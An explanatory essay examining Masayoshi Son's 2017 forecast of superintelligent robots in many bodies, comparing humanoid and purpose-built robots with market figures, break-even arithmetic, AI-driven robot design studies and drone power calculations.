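# Will superintelligence have many kinds of body, and will one AI design dominate?

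## Masayoshi Son's 2017 forecast of superintelligence in many bodies

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built it yet. Some people expect it to be one vast program in a data centre, while others expect billions of clever machines that fly, swim and walk. Masayoshi Son, the founder and chief executive of the Japanese telecommunications and investment company SoftBank Group, presented the second view in a keynote speech on 27 February 2017 at Mobile World Congress, the mobile phone industry's yearly trade show in Barcelona.

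An AI's embodiment is the physical machine through which it senses and acts, including its shape, size, sensors and motors. A delivery drone is one embodiment and a factory arm is another. Nearly all current AI runs on neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units tuned by training on data. A model architecture is the design of a neural network, which fixes the operations the network performs and their order. It doesn't fix what the network learns, so two companies can use the same architecture to produce models that have learned quite different things.

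### The speech and its figures

Son spoke only briefly about bodies. He said that if superintelligence went into moving robots, daily life would change dramatically, and people could expect robots of all kinds. Futurism, which has the fullest account, quotes his list as "Flying, swimming, big, micro, run, two legs, four legs, 100 legs." Fierce Network quotes it as "Flying, driving, swimming, tiny". Son expected all this within thirty years. By then, he said, a single chip would have an IQ of 10,000, and the chip in a person's shoe would be smarter than the person.

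The news reports differ on many of the other figures. Reuters' *SoftBank Predicts Big Things for ARM's Internet of Things Business* (2017) gives ten billion smart robots by 2040. Axios (2017), covering a speech that Son gave in New York that September, gives ten billion robots and ten billion people by 2047. The dates probably differ because Son kept talking about the next thirty years, while the robot forecast kept its original date. He first drew up a thirty-year vision in 2010, so the charts in SoftBank Group's (2015) slides, which already included the ten billion robots, run from 2010 to 2040. By 2017, his thirty years ended in 2047.

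The slides show transistor counts growing a millionfold in thirty years, as Futurism reported, so the "30 times" in Total Telecom appears to be a mistake. Pressman (2017), in *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*, put the future computer's IQ at 1,000 times the human average, but an IQ of 10,000 is only 100 times the average of 100.

According to The Drum's *Softbank CEO at MWC*, the ten billion robots in Son's forecast included smart cars. This matters to the forecast because, if self-driving cars count as robots, a good part of his robot population could look much like today's cars.

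### From transistors to a hundred legs

The argument is older than the speech. Son gave most of it to SoftBank's shareholders in 2010, in a talk that the company still publishes as SoftBank Group's *SoftBank's Next 30-Year Vision*. Put together with the 2017 version, it runs like this:

1. A computer works by switches called transistors, which are either on or off. Brain cells work the same way.
2. The human cerebrum has about 30 billion cells, and a single chip will have more transistors than that by 2018.
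3. Chips will go on improving, a millionfold in thirty years, while the brain stays as it is. So chips will become far smarter than people.
4. A "brain computer" joined to motors is a robot.
5. Therefore superintelligent robots of every kind will appear.

The first step gets the biology wrong. A transistor is a simple switch, while a neuron takes in signals from thousands of other neurons, through connections whose strengths change as the animal learns, and sends out pulses at varying rates. Nobody knows how many transistors are equivalent to one neuron, so the year in which the transistor count passes the neuron count has no special meaning.

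The neuron figure is also low. Futurism pointed out that many estimates put the brain at 86 billion neurons, though Son's 2010 text refers to the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, so some of the gap may come from counting different things. The error is fairly harmless because the transistor count on Son's slides grows tenfold between 2010 and 2018, and at that pace a neuron count nearly three times as high delays the crossing by less than four years. The later growth he projects is shakier. Growing tenfold every eight years gives a factor of about 5,600 over thirty years, so growth on his chart has to speed up sharply after 2018 to reach a factor of a million.

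Even a 5,600-fold increase would take chips well past the brain's cell count. Son's best point in Barcelona was that human brains have had the same number of neurons for thousands of years, so a transistor count that keeps growing will eventually overtake them. But even a chip with a trillion transistors does nothing without a program. Son seemed to know this in 2010, when he said that a brain computer would have to gather its own knowledge and program itself. His forecast depends on that ability, and adding transistors doesn't provide it. Researchers had to find methods by which machines learn from data. The methods they found turned out to need enormous amounts of computing hardware, so Son's conclusion has held up better than his argument for it.

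Son's forecast of an IQ of 10,000 is best read as "very much smarter", because an IQ score compares a person with other people. His slides show the usual bell curve, centred on 100 and marked in steps of 15 points. A score of 10,000 would be 660 steps above the centre, where there is nobody to compare it with.

Son's forecast of many kinds of body has almost no argument behind it. The number of transistors on a chip has no bearing on whether robots will have two legs or a hundred. The closest thing to a reason is a remark from 2010 that the hard part of a robot is the brain function that tells the muscles what to do. If that's right, better control would remove one obstacle to strange bodies, because a capable AI could do much of the work of coordinating all those legs. But better control could just as easily reduce the variety. A machine with two legs, two hands and a good enough mind could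 sweep a floor and then drive a forklift, so its owner would have less reason to buy a special machine for each job.

Superintelligence could lead to more kinds of body or fewer, so other factors have to decide which. Aircraft have to be light and deep-sea machines have to withstand pressure, which favors different bodies, but a factory that makes a million copies of one robot can sell it cheaply. Drones, robot submarines and four-legged robots all existed in 2017, before superintelligence, so their variety can't have depended on it. Son predicted a "Cambrian explosion" of smart devices, referring to the period some 540 million years ago when most of the main animal body plans appear in the fossil record. The comparison is awkward for the argument that superintelligence will produce many kinds of body, because Cambrian animals diversified even though they had very simple brains or none.

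### What Son stood to gain

SoftBank bought Arm, a British chip designer, for $32 billion in 2016. Son said the growth in computing power was "why I acquired ARM" (The Japan Times, 2017). Arm collects royalties on chips that use its designs, so it earns more when more objects have their own chips. VentureBeat (2017) reported that the company had sold 100 billion chips in its history and that Son expected it to sell a trillion over the next twenty years.

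Son was also raising money for the Vision Fund, a technology investment fund that SoftBank was setting up with Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The Vision Fund was meant to reach $100 billion but apparently had not yet done so. The Kurzweil Library's *Billionaire Softbank CEO Masayoshi Son plans to invest in singularity* (2017) reports the news site TechCrunch's view that the keynote was also a sales pitch to further partners. Son told the audience that he was in a hurry to gather cash because superintelligence was coming.

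Son's financial interest doesn't make his forecast false, and he had at least committed SoftBank's money to it. But the interest does favour one kind of forecast, because the owner of Arm does well if intelligence sits inside the device, whether the device is a shoe or a swimming robot. A company that rented out data centres would have had reason to predict simple, cheap machines taking orders from a distant computer. Son had some reason to predict that too, since SoftBank had put $1 billion into OneWeb, a satellite company, and he explained that drones and driverless vehicles would need a connection wherever they went. He didn't settle in the speech how much of the thinking would happen on board.

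Son's forecasts are best read with a caveat he gave in the 2010 text: "We are not futurists." He went on to say that the aim was to carry out the vision, not to predict the future accurately.

### Son's robots in 2026

Son still predicts superintelligence, but he now expects it sooner. In 2010, he included robots with brain computers in a sketch of the world 300 years ahead. In 2017, he said they were thirty years away. By June 2024, he was saying that artificial superintelligence could come within ten years, according to Telecomlive's *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son talks up artificial super intelligence ambitions*. Two years later, he promised to stay in charge into his seventies to bring it about, and defined it as being 10,000 times smarter than a human, according to AsiaOne's *Talk of a bubble is 'blasphemy against AI', says SoftBank's Son* (2026). In Barcelona, he had used 10,000 as an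 IQ, which is 100 times the average, so the new definition is a hundred times higher.

In *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider*, Son (2026) drops the hundred legs he described in the speech. He writes about "physical ASI", meaning superintelligence connected to robots, and lists space, deep water, disaster sites, factories, building sites and farms as places where it would work. This is a better case for a variety of bodies than the one in the speech, because it starts from the jobs. However intelligent a machine is, working on the sea floor poses different problems from working in a wheat field.

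SoftBank has invested in several kinds of robot body. The company told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had more than 30 robot-related holdings, according to Mynavi News' *ソフトバンクG、決算でフィジカルAI戦略を説明 ロボット関連30社超に投資* (2026). They include Gravis Robotics, which automates construction machines, AutoStore, which builds warehouse systems, and Zipline, which delivers goods by drone. None of these machines swims or is microscopic, and all three firms make equipment for a narrow range of jobs.

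The bodies that drew the most attention did worse. Wallstreetcn's *孙正义携60亿美元杀回人形机器人赛道* (2026) reviews SoftBank's record with them. SoftBank launched Pepper, a sociable robot with a tablet on its chest, in 2014 and stopped production in 2020 after about 27,000 units. It bought Boston Dynamics, maker of the four-legged Spot and the humanoid Atlas, in 2017, then sold control to the carmaker Hyundai in 2021. Hyundai announced in July 2026 that it would buy the last of SoftBank's shares. Reports emerged a month later that SoftBank wanted a majority stake in 1X at a valuation of about $6 billion. 1X offers a household humanoid for $20,000. Neither SoftBank nor 1X had announced a deal.

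In October 2025, SoftBank agreed to its largest robot purchase, a $5.375 billion deal for the robotics business of ABB, a Swiss engineering group known for industrial arms. China has since prohibited the acquisition, but the two companies are still working on it, according to RTTNews' *China Blocks SoftBank's Acquisition Of ABB Robotics Business* (2026). UA.News' *China blocks SoftBank's deal for ABB robotics unit* notes that Beijing has tightened control over important data leaving the country, and that robot makers need data to improve their machines.

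The portfolio is decent evidence that customers will pay for several kinds of body at the present level of AI, but weak evidence about superintelligence. An investor who holds thirty robot companies may not know which one will win.

### Bodies, designs and systems

Wallstreetcn found no evidence that 1X and ABB had formed a common technical system with OpenAI, SoftBank's main partner for AI models. The 1X humanoid runs on a model that 1X developed itself. So one investor can back many kinds of machine that don't share a single AI system. How many bodies there will be is therefore a separate question from how many model architectures or separate systems there will be.

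A system here is anything that makes its own decisions. A thousand drones under one controller are one system, but if each drone decides for itself, they are a thousand systems, even if they all run copies of the same model. The three answers can combine in eight ways, and an imaginary example of each shows that none is absurd.

| Kinds of body | Model designs | Separate systems | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
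| Many | Many | Many | Makers of drones, diggers and submarines each develop their own kind of AI |
| Many | Many | One | A city's central controller runs trains and drones, with a different kind of network for each |
| Many | One | Many | Rival firms train their own models on the same architecture, each for its own machine |
| Many | One | One | A single model in a data centre steers drones, diggers and submarines |
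| One | Many | Many | Rival firms sell near-identical humanoids with differently designed networks |
| One | Many | One | One controller runs a fleet of humanoids, with one kind of network for speech and another for balance |
| One | One | Many | Households own the same humanoid with the same model, and each robot serves its own household |
| One | One | One | A single model directs every humanoid in a worldwide fleet |

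Son's list of robots fits any of the first four rows.

For now the evidence has to come from AI that falls short of superintelligence, and from the direction of change as that AI improves. Son's forecast about bodies gains support if machines built for one job continue to compete with general-purpose robots as both get better software, and more so if robots spread in new shapes that nobody could control before. It loses support if humanoids, or any other single body, start taking over work from delivery drones and warehouse systems. Counting robot types isn't enough, because a drone with a simple autopilot adds to the variety of machines but isn't evidence of which bodies a superintelligence would use.

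If the best laboratories are free to choose any architecture and keep choosing the same one for language, images and robot control, even after well-funded alternatives have had a fair trial at full scale, that is evidence that one design will dominate. The obvious candidate is the transformer, which came out in 2017, the year of Son's speech, and is used in most leading models today. Leading models with clearly different designs, in different fields or at different companies, would be evidence against a single dominant design.

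The number of systems depends on who or what controls the machines. A single system would look more likely if one developer pulled so far ahead that the rest stopped catching up, or if machines with different owners came under the same controller. Developers staying close in capability, or governments keeping robots and their data under national control, would suggest several systems. China's decision on ABB is a small piece of evidence for several systems.

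## Humanoid robots and purpose-built machines

Son's list of robots ranged from two-legged ones to hundred-legged ones, and investors have since put a great deal of money into two-legged ones. A humanoid is a robot shaped roughly like a person. The companies that make humanoids want them to be general-purpose, meaning able to do many different jobs. A purpose-built robot, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, has a body for one job or a narrow range of jobs. The more work humanoids take over from purpose-built robots, the less accurate Son's forecast of many kinds of body will be.

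The chief executive of Figure, a humanoid company, thinks the world could have either millions of types of robot that each do one task, or one type of humanoid that does millions of tasks. Rodney Brooks quotes this view and argues against it in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Brooks has built robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner and two humanoids for factories, and his current company makes wheeled robots for warehouses. Both he and the people he disagrees with have a commercial interest in the answer.

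### The case for one body

People built the world to suit themselves. Stairs, ladders, door handles and power drills all fit a body of about human height with two legs and two hands, so a firm that buys humanoid robots shouldn't have to rebuild its premises. According to UnHerd, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made the economic version of this argument in 2023, when he wrote that "true economic growth from AI happens when you don't need to design for robots".

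There is still plenty of work for humanoid robots that purpose-built machines haven't taken over. Factories have used robot arms for sixty years, yet the world average is still only 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees, according to the latest figures from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, published in September (IFR 2026).

Training data gives humanoids a second advantage. A robot's policy is the program that turns its sensor readings and instructions into movements. Developers usually train a policy on examples, and collecting them is slow because a person has to steer the robot through the same task hundreds of times. Figure argues that a humanoid can learn from ordinary video of people because it sees and moves much as we do. Tesla records its workers folding T-shirts and picking things up while they wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras.

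Other companies go further to get data, according to a 2026 feature in the Hindustan Times. Asimov, a San Francisco startup, pays people to wear sensors through their working day and sometimes covers their entire salary. It also runs a cleaning firm that offers a free first visit of three hours because the cleaner records the customer's kitchen. AgiBot of Shanghai has a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" with a mock convenience store, where people operate robots by remote control.

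Every robot sold can also send back data. The head of one Californian robotics company estimates that 10,000 robots would gather training data much faster than YouTube adds video. If so, the first kind of body to sell in large numbers would get the best software, which would help sell more of them. The humanoid could then win through lock-in, where a technology stays dominant because so much depends on it, even if a rival would be as good or better. But lock-in would happen this way only if data from one kind of body were of little use for training another.

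Humanoid robots have also become cheaper. In the mid-2000s, Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, had a humanoid that cost around $1 million. He says an equivalent machine from a big Chinese manufacturer now costs about $50,000. According to the Hindustan Times feature, the average price of a humanoid from Unitree, one of those manufacturers, fell 72%, from 593,400 yuan (about $82,600) in 2023 to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000) in 2025. Longer production runs should lower prices further.

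Some of that fall in price has little to do with the human shape, though. According to the same feature, drones created a market for small, strong motors and electric cars led to better batteries. Wheeled robots can use both of these too. A company's average price also falls when smaller, cheaper models make up more of its sales.

The price of humanoid robots can't keep falling as computer prices did. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's estimate that today's machines are perhaps four times as large as they need to be to lift what people lift, which might eventually allow a fourfold price cut. Unitree's average price fell by a factor of 3.6 in two years. Brooks was talking about machines that do real work with real loads, so this doesn't refute his estimate, but it makes it look rather cautious.

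One robot body for many tasks probably makes the most sense in the home. A factory has room for a dozen specialised machines, but a flat doesn't have room for separate robots for ironing, cooking and washing dishes. Most of those chores need arms and something like hands. Whether the robot also needs legs is a separate question, and legs cause much of the trouble with humanoid robots.

### Legs and wheels

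Reflex, a company in Brooklyn, makes a two-metre-tall robot, also called Reflex, with multi-jointed arms, pincers for hands and a wheeled pedestal instead of legs. It can answer the door to couriers. It fits through human doorways and reaches human shelves, so it has much of the advantage claimed for the human shape.

A wheeled robot can't climb stairs. Second Thoughts, a newsletter on AI, adds that it can't step over clutter or angle itself to reach into a cupboard. But it can carry more weight than a two-legged robot and is less likely to topple. Two-legged robots typically run for a few hours before they need recharging, and overheating is a serious problem, since a human-sized robot gives off about twice as much heat as a person. Second Thoughts expects engineers to get round the battery limit with spare packs or a cable.

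Brooks explains why robot legs use so much energy. When we walk, our tendons store energy on one step and release it on the next. Some purely mechanical walkers can walk down a gentle slope without a motor. Today's humanoids are stiff by comparison, and powerful motors keep them upright by pumping in energy whenever they start to tip. The legs push that extra energy into the ground if the robot recovers, but if it falls, the metal legs swing through the air and can hit anyone nearby hard.

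Size makes this much worse. Multiplying every length of a robot by *s* multiplies its mass by *s*³, so a robot 50% taller is about 3.4 times as heavy, and one twice as tall is eight times as heavy. Brooks concludes that doubling the size of today's fairly safe small humanoids means at least eight times the energy. For a fall, the figure is sixteen, because the energy released is the robot's weight multiplied by the height its centre of mass drops, and that height doubles too. Brooks advises staying three metres away from any full-size robot that is walking.

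A reader who seemed to speak for Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, replied under the essay that the industry is extending its safety standards to humanoids. Until then, the reader said, a humanoid can work behind a barrier, as other industrial robots do. That is a reasonable answer on safety, but it weakens the case for humanoids. A humanoid behind a barrier isn't sharing a workplace with people, and its owner could have put a purpose-built machine there instead.

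Humanoid robots have quickly become better at walking and running. At the 2025 Beijing half-marathon, the robots stumbled and broke down, but a year later several outran human participants. A race is still a poor test of how a robot handles unexpected events, such as a toddler wandering into the kitchen. Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls this the "blind gymnast" problem, in which a robot that has practised a routine millions of times in simulation performs it well until it meets something the simulation didn't include, such as a kerb.

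Better software can help a robot notice the kerb, but a two-legged robot will still fall over if it loses power. This is why Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, favours "centaur" robots, which have arms and a head on a wheeled base. He explained this in the Scientific American interview *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*.

### Hands and touch

Brooks's main argument is that nobody has a good way to turn touch into data. Humanoid companies hope to train neural networks on video of human hands, as developers have done very successfully with huge amounts of speech, pictures and text. But in those earlier cases, he says, engineers first put the data into a form that people had developed for other purposes. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs, cameras had turned scenes into images, and writing had turned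 language into symbols. We can't similarly record the feel of a shirt button, store it and play it back to someone else.

Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden to show that touch matters. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After the researchers numb her fingertips, she drops matches and takes four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 of the relevant touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Robot hands have nothing comparable that can survive heavy use.

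The experiment isn't enough to prove Brooks's point, because the woman had always lit matches with feeling in her fingers. A machine that never had touch might learn to rely on something else.

It seems that robots can do some delicate tasks without force sensing. In his essay, Brooks pointed to fifteen household tasks that Holson had just proposed as a "Humanoid Olympics", including hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out. Holson had expected the hardest to take a year or more. Within months, the company Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15, and its robot spread peanut butter and used a key without any force sensing. Holson thinks this works because a wrist camera shows the rubber fingers bending and the bread squashing, and the policy can infer the forces from that. He used to think home robots were at least fifteen years away and now thinks they are at least six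 years away.

This seriously weakens Brooks's argument about touch, but it does little to support the case for humanoids. The robot used simple grippers, and if a pincer and a camera can handle a dog poop bag, fewer jobs need an expensive five-fingered hand. Brooks notes that the most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel jaws, a design from the 1960s, and that the German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties of it.

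Reliability is the bigger obstacle now. Holson warns that a robot that can do a task might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data. Some very capable AI models also still struggle to grasp objects. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a simulation in which nine leading language models steered a humanoid through a warehouse perfectly but put only five dishes in the rack in 90 attempts.

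Experts disagree widely about how long this will take. Scientific American contrasts Brooks, who wrote that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away, with Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, who said in March 2025 that a solution was a few years away. The peanut butter example supports Huang, at least on dexterity. Both forecasts leave open whether dexterous robots will have legs.

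### Jack Clark's change of view

Clark became more doubtful about humanoids after his 2023 remark. In 2025, he read an Amazon paper about a specialised robot that stows items in the company's warehouses. He wrote that the best automation was coming from highly specific hardware and a system built around a few core tasks, and that this should temper expectations for two-legged robots in the short term. But he said he would have to admit he was wrong if two-legged robots arrived together with generally capable AI.

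By 2026, he was more hopeful. In a lecture in Oxford, he predicted that by April 2028 two-legged robots would "begin to do useful work in the real world in partnership with human tradespeople". UnHerd suggests better robots and faster progress in AI as possible reasons for the change, but doesn't settle on either.

Clark's exception matters because superintelligence would be far more capable than the AI he had in mind. He is right that general intelligence would make a general body more useful, since a plumber's hands are little use without knowledge of pipes. But it would also make a specialised body more useful, since a machine on wheels can do more if it is intelligent. Superintelligence could also redesign the job to suit the machine, which is how automation has often worked. Brooks points out that shipping companies switched to soft packaging partly because suction cups grip it well.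 The British grocery company Ocado built warehouses with grids for its robots to roll across. A drone can inspect a roof that a person would need a ladder to reach.

Josef Chen, who runs the restaurant robotics company Kaikaku AI, compares humanoids to pick-up trucks on a building site. People like having a pick-up because it can do a bit of everything, but they still bring in a digger to dig. The comparison seems about right where there is plenty of one kind of work to do. Where no job lasts longer than ten minutes, a humanoid might be all anyone wants.

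Hyperdimensional's *A Cascade of Conscientiousness*, an essay introducing a robotics policy project, calls humanoids "one narrow slice" of the machines to come. But it also argues that the largest gains will come where the bottleneck is having a capable person on the spot, as in house building, elder care and plumbing. Automating the driver of a 400-ton mining truck saves little, because fuel and maintenance cost far more than the driver's wage. Jobs that need a person on site tend to involve many small, different tasks in one place, which favours a general-purpose robot, though not necessarily one with legs.

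### What customers buy

Most humanoids don't yet do the work their makers advertise. Counterpoint, a research firm, found that more than 60% of robot shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research, according to the Hindustan Times feature. The figure must refer to humanoids, because other kinds of robot sell mainly for ordinary work. Companies that buy humanoids to collect data for training humanoids are betting on future customers, so their purchases aren't evidence that those customers exist.

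Most robots that do ordinary work look nothing like people. IFR (2026) counted a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, up 9%, and more than 600,000 new installations that year. Companies also bought almost 250,000 professional service robots (robots that do commercial work outside manufacturing), up 24% from 2024. Of these, 117,000 were transport and logistics robots.

IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) reports sales of just over 199,000 professional service robots in 2024, plus nearly 16,700 medical robots, which the federation counts separately. The professional service total included 102,900 transport robots and more than 42,000 hospitality robots, according to IFR's *service robots see global growth boom*.

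Transport robots fell from about 52% of professional service robots sold in 2024 to about 47% in 2025. Sales of all other types combined rose nearly 40%, from roughly 96,000 to 133,000. This is modest evidence that variety is increasing, though broad categories can hide variety within them. A "transport robot", for example, might be a flat cart or a driverless forklift.

Industrial robots are weaker evidence for variety in robot bodies than their numbers suggest. A standard arm can weld, paint or pack boxes depending on the tool attached to it, so the tool provides much of the specialisation. Factories already get some of the benefits of a general-purpose body without buying humanoids.

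To win this market, a humanoid has to beat purpose-built machines that already work well. According to IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026), the standard is to match traditional automation on cycle time, energy use and maintenance costs. A humanoid that takes twice as long to move a box needs to be much cheaper or useful for other tasks.

### A break-even example

Simple arithmetic shows when a purpose-built machine is worth designing. Suppose, for illustration, that one costs $5 million to design plus $20,000 per unit, and works twice as fast as a humanoid that costs $50,000.

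One purpose-built machine does the work of two humanoids. *N* purpose-built machines cost $5 million plus $20,000 × *N*, while the humanoids for the same work cost $100,000 × *N*. Each purpose-built machine therefore saves $80,000 before the fixed $5 million is counted. Since $5 million divided by $80,000 is 62.5, the purpose-built machines are cheaper overall if the customer needs at least 63 of them.

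The break-even number of special machines is *D* / (*kH* − *P*), where *D* is the design cost, *k* is how many times faster the special machine works, *H* is the humanoid's price and *P* is the special machine's price.

| Change to the example | Saving per special machine | Break-even number |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $80,000 | 62.5, so it wins at 63 |
| AI cuts the design cost to $500,000 | $80,000 | 6.25, so it wins at 7 |
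| The humanoid's price falls to $20,000 | $20,000 | 250, where costs are equal |
| Both | $20,000 | 25, where costs are equal |
| The job takes up only a quarter of the special machine's time | $5,000 | 1,000, where costs are equal |

In this example, a tenfold cut in design cost lowers the threshold from 63 to 7, which favours many bodies, while a 60% cut in the humanoid's price raises it to 250, which favours one. Both changes are plausible. 1X already sells a humanoid for $20,000, the price after that cut, although a robot at that price may not do the work that the example assumes.

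The last row puts numbers on the argument about cramped homes. It assumes the humanoids can do other useful work for the rest of the day. If the special machine is busy only a fifth of the time, it replaces $20,000 worth of humanoid but also costs $20,000, so no production run is long enough to pay for the design.

Companies bought 117,000 transport robots in 2025, far more than even a threshold of 1,000. So special machines should remain the better choice for common jobs that run all day, and humanoids should do best at rare or brief ones. If superintelligence made design almost free, special machines would also be the better choice for many rare jobs, provided that *kH* was still larger than *P*. But the example leaves out repairs, energy and changes to buildings, and it assumes that a machine costs $20,000 whether the factory makes seven or seven thousand. In practice, short runs cost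 more per machine, unless designers can use standard parts.

### Bodies that machines design

AI might cut the cost of design, because programs have been designing robot bodies for more than thirty years. In 1994, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of simple blocks and joints, developing their bodies and controllers together. His program generated creatures at random, scored them on tasks such as swimming and walking, copied the best ones with small changes, and repeated the process. Some of them moved in ways an engineer would be unlikely to think of, but they existed only in simulation.

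In 2000, Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack evolved designs for machines made of bars and actuators (the parts that produce movement), then had a 3D printer make the bodies. People still had to fit the motors. The machines could do little more than crawl across a table.

Evolution by trial and error wastes many trials. In a 2023 paper in the journal *PNAS*, David Matthews and colleagues used a faster method. Their program calculates how changing each part of a robot's body would affect its walking, then changes the parts accordingly. In 26 seconds, it turned a random shape that couldn't walk into one that could. The team cast the design in soft silicone, and the robot walked when they pumped air in and out of it.

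Researchers at Northwestern University have since evolved and built sturdier robots, which they call "metamachines", from identical modules, each with its own motor, sensors and computer. VICE's *Scientists Taught an AI to ‘Evolve’ Robots, Then Built the Weirdest Ones* describes one as looking like three burned logs. A metamachine can turn itself upright and keep moving after it loses a limb, and a single module can keep moving on its own. These bodies are new, but a robot must do much more than move around before anyone will pay for its work.

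Other projects start with a task and design the body to suit it. In *Transformer Transformer*, Ha, Liu and Song present a model that generates a complete robot design from a demonstration of a movement, including the joints, motors and weights. They built one of its designs, for flinging out cloth, using an existing two-armed platform. The new design followed the intended movement with 73% less error than the platform's original design, and its top joint speed was 30% lower. This is good evidence that a custom body can beat a decent general one at a particular task, though it comes from only one robot and one task.

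General AI models have begun to design robots as well. Banyan Hill's *The Robot Revolution Is About to Get Weird*, an investment newsletter, describes LuxoBench, a 2026 test that gave several leading models the concept of a small robotic desk lamp and asked them to choose the components, work out how they fit together and write the software. One design used a Raspberry Pi computer, a camera and small motors, with parts costing less than $250. Nobody had built the designs, so the test gives no evidence that the lamps would work.

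Robot designs that work in simulation can fail when built. In *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) had AI agents design small robots to cross obstacles such as a wall, a rope and a narrow bridge, using toy-style bricks, motors and sometimes a 3D-printed part. At first, the team relied on a simulator built from public data about the parts. Fifteen designs passed in the simulator, but none crossed the real course when built. Tyres slipped and joints came apart. One kind of pin held less than a fifth of the load assumed in the simulator.

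An agent then requested measurements of the parts and used them, along with videos of the failures, to improve the simulator. After that, 66% of the designs that passed in simulation also worked in reality. The rate was 77% on the easiest obstacles and 42% on the hardest. On the two easier levels, the agents also watched videos of their robots failing and tried again, which raised the success rate from 73% to 93%. In all, the researchers built 135 robots by hand.

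RoboBuilder also compared using one robot for every obstacle with using separate robots. Each of the four AI agents could design separate robots for at least nine of the ten easiest obstacles. When each agent had to design one robot to cross all ten, none of the four designs crossed more than six of the real obstacles. The obstacles required conflicting features, since bumps need ground clearance, a bridge needs a narrow body, and a wall needs reach. Teams of specialist agents raised the figure to seven out of ten, but only in simulation.

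That result favours purpose-built machines, but a humanoid wouldn't face quite the same problem. The brick robots could use at most four motor outputs and followed a timed program without sensing anything. People can cross a bridge and climb a wall with the same body partly because they can see what they are doing and have many more joints. A robot with sensors and more joints could adapt in the same way, though it would cost more.

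Nehme and colleagues found that designs for the same obstacle resembled one another even when different AI models had made them. The models had almost complete freedom, but 87 of the 120 final designs used wheels and another 8 used treads. The other 25 used legs, rotors or arms, mostly where the obstacle required them, and passed 44% of their tasks, against 79% for the wheeled designs. Free design may therefore lead to many variations on a few good ideas, with unusual bodies, such as those with a hundred legs, appearing only where they are useful.

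The agents needed a median of about ten simulations for each successful robot design. Building the robots was slower. The typical successful design had 114 pieces, 2.6 times as many as the leanest design that passed the same task, and took a person about 80 minutes to assemble. The agents had no reason to make their robots easier to build, since none of the tasks rewarded it.

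## Flying and swimming machines

Son's list of robots began with flying and swimming ones, and humanoids won't compete with them for most jobs. A robot with legs can't film a forest fire from above or spend months at sea measuring water temperature. These kinds of body will almost certainly survive, but it is less clear how intelligent they can be. A flying machine has to lift and power any computer it carries, though it can instead use one on the ground by radio. A submerged machine mostly can't use a remote computer this way, because radio waves fade quickly in seawater.

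### The power needed to hover

A drone hovers by pushing air downwards. Suppose its rotors sweep a total area *A* and draw air through at speed *v*. If the air has density *ρ*, a mass of *ρAv* passes through every second. In the ideal case, the air ends up moving at 2*v* below the rotors, so the upward thrust is 2*ρAv*². To hover, the thrust must equal the drone's weight, *mg*, where *m* is its mass and *g* is the strength of gravity. That fixes *v*, and the power is the thrust multiplied by *v*:

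*P* = √((*mg*)³ / (2*ρA*))

A 1 kg drone with four rotors, each about 18 cm across, has about 0.1 square metres of rotor area. To hover in air with a density of about 1.2 kg per cubic metre, it must push air through the rotors at about 6.4 metres a second, which takes about 63 watts. A 100-watt computer, which uses about as much power as a fast laptop at full load, would raise the total to about 163 watts.

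The computer also adds weight. The power needed to hover grows as mass^1.5, so if the computer and its cooling add half a kilogram, hovering alone takes 115 watts and the drone needs 215 watts in total. A battery that could keep the drone up for an hour without the computer now lasts less than 18 minutes.

Real rotors waste some power, partly through drag on the blades. *Reducing the Power Required for Multi-UAV Tethered Payload Transportation* (2026), a paper on groups of drones carrying one load, uses the same formula and then divides by a "figure of merit", a measure of how close a rotor comes to the ideal. With a plausible figure of merit of 0.6, the 63 watts become 105. The 100-watt computer would still roughly double the power demand.

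Engineers can recover some of this by changing the body. Quadrupling the rotor area halves the hover power, but the larger drone can't fit through some windows. A fixed wing saves more. A 1 kg aeroplane whose lift is ten times its drag needs only about 15 watts to fly at 15 metres a second, but it can't hover to inspect something. These trade-offs are one reason flying robots come in several shapes, and better software won't remove them.

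Shrinking the drone makes the computing problem worse. If every length halves, the mass falls to 125 grams and the hover power to 5.5 watts. Motors take nearly 95% of a very small drone's power, according to *MEbots* (2025), which describes a tool for simulating robots together with their chips. At that share, the 125-gram drone would have about 0.3 watts for its camera, radio and computer together.

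### Small networks that fly many aircraft

Keeping a drone in the air takes very little computing. In *RAPTOR* (2025), Eschmann, Albani and Loianno flew ten different quadrotors (drones with four rotors) with a single policy of 2,084 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Large language models have many billions of parameters. At four bytes each, RAPTOR's parameters take up about 8 kilobytes.

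The researchers simulated 1,000 quadrotors with different weights, sizes and motors. They trained a separate policy for each by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. Then they trained one small network to imitate all 1,000. This network gets no data on which aircraft it is flying, so it has to infer that from how the aircraft responds to its commands. It does this within milliseconds, using a memory of 16 numbers. A simple formula could recover an aircraft's thrust-to-weight ratio from that memory quite accurately, which suggests that the memory holds information about the aircraft's body. All the training took about a day and a half on one laptop.

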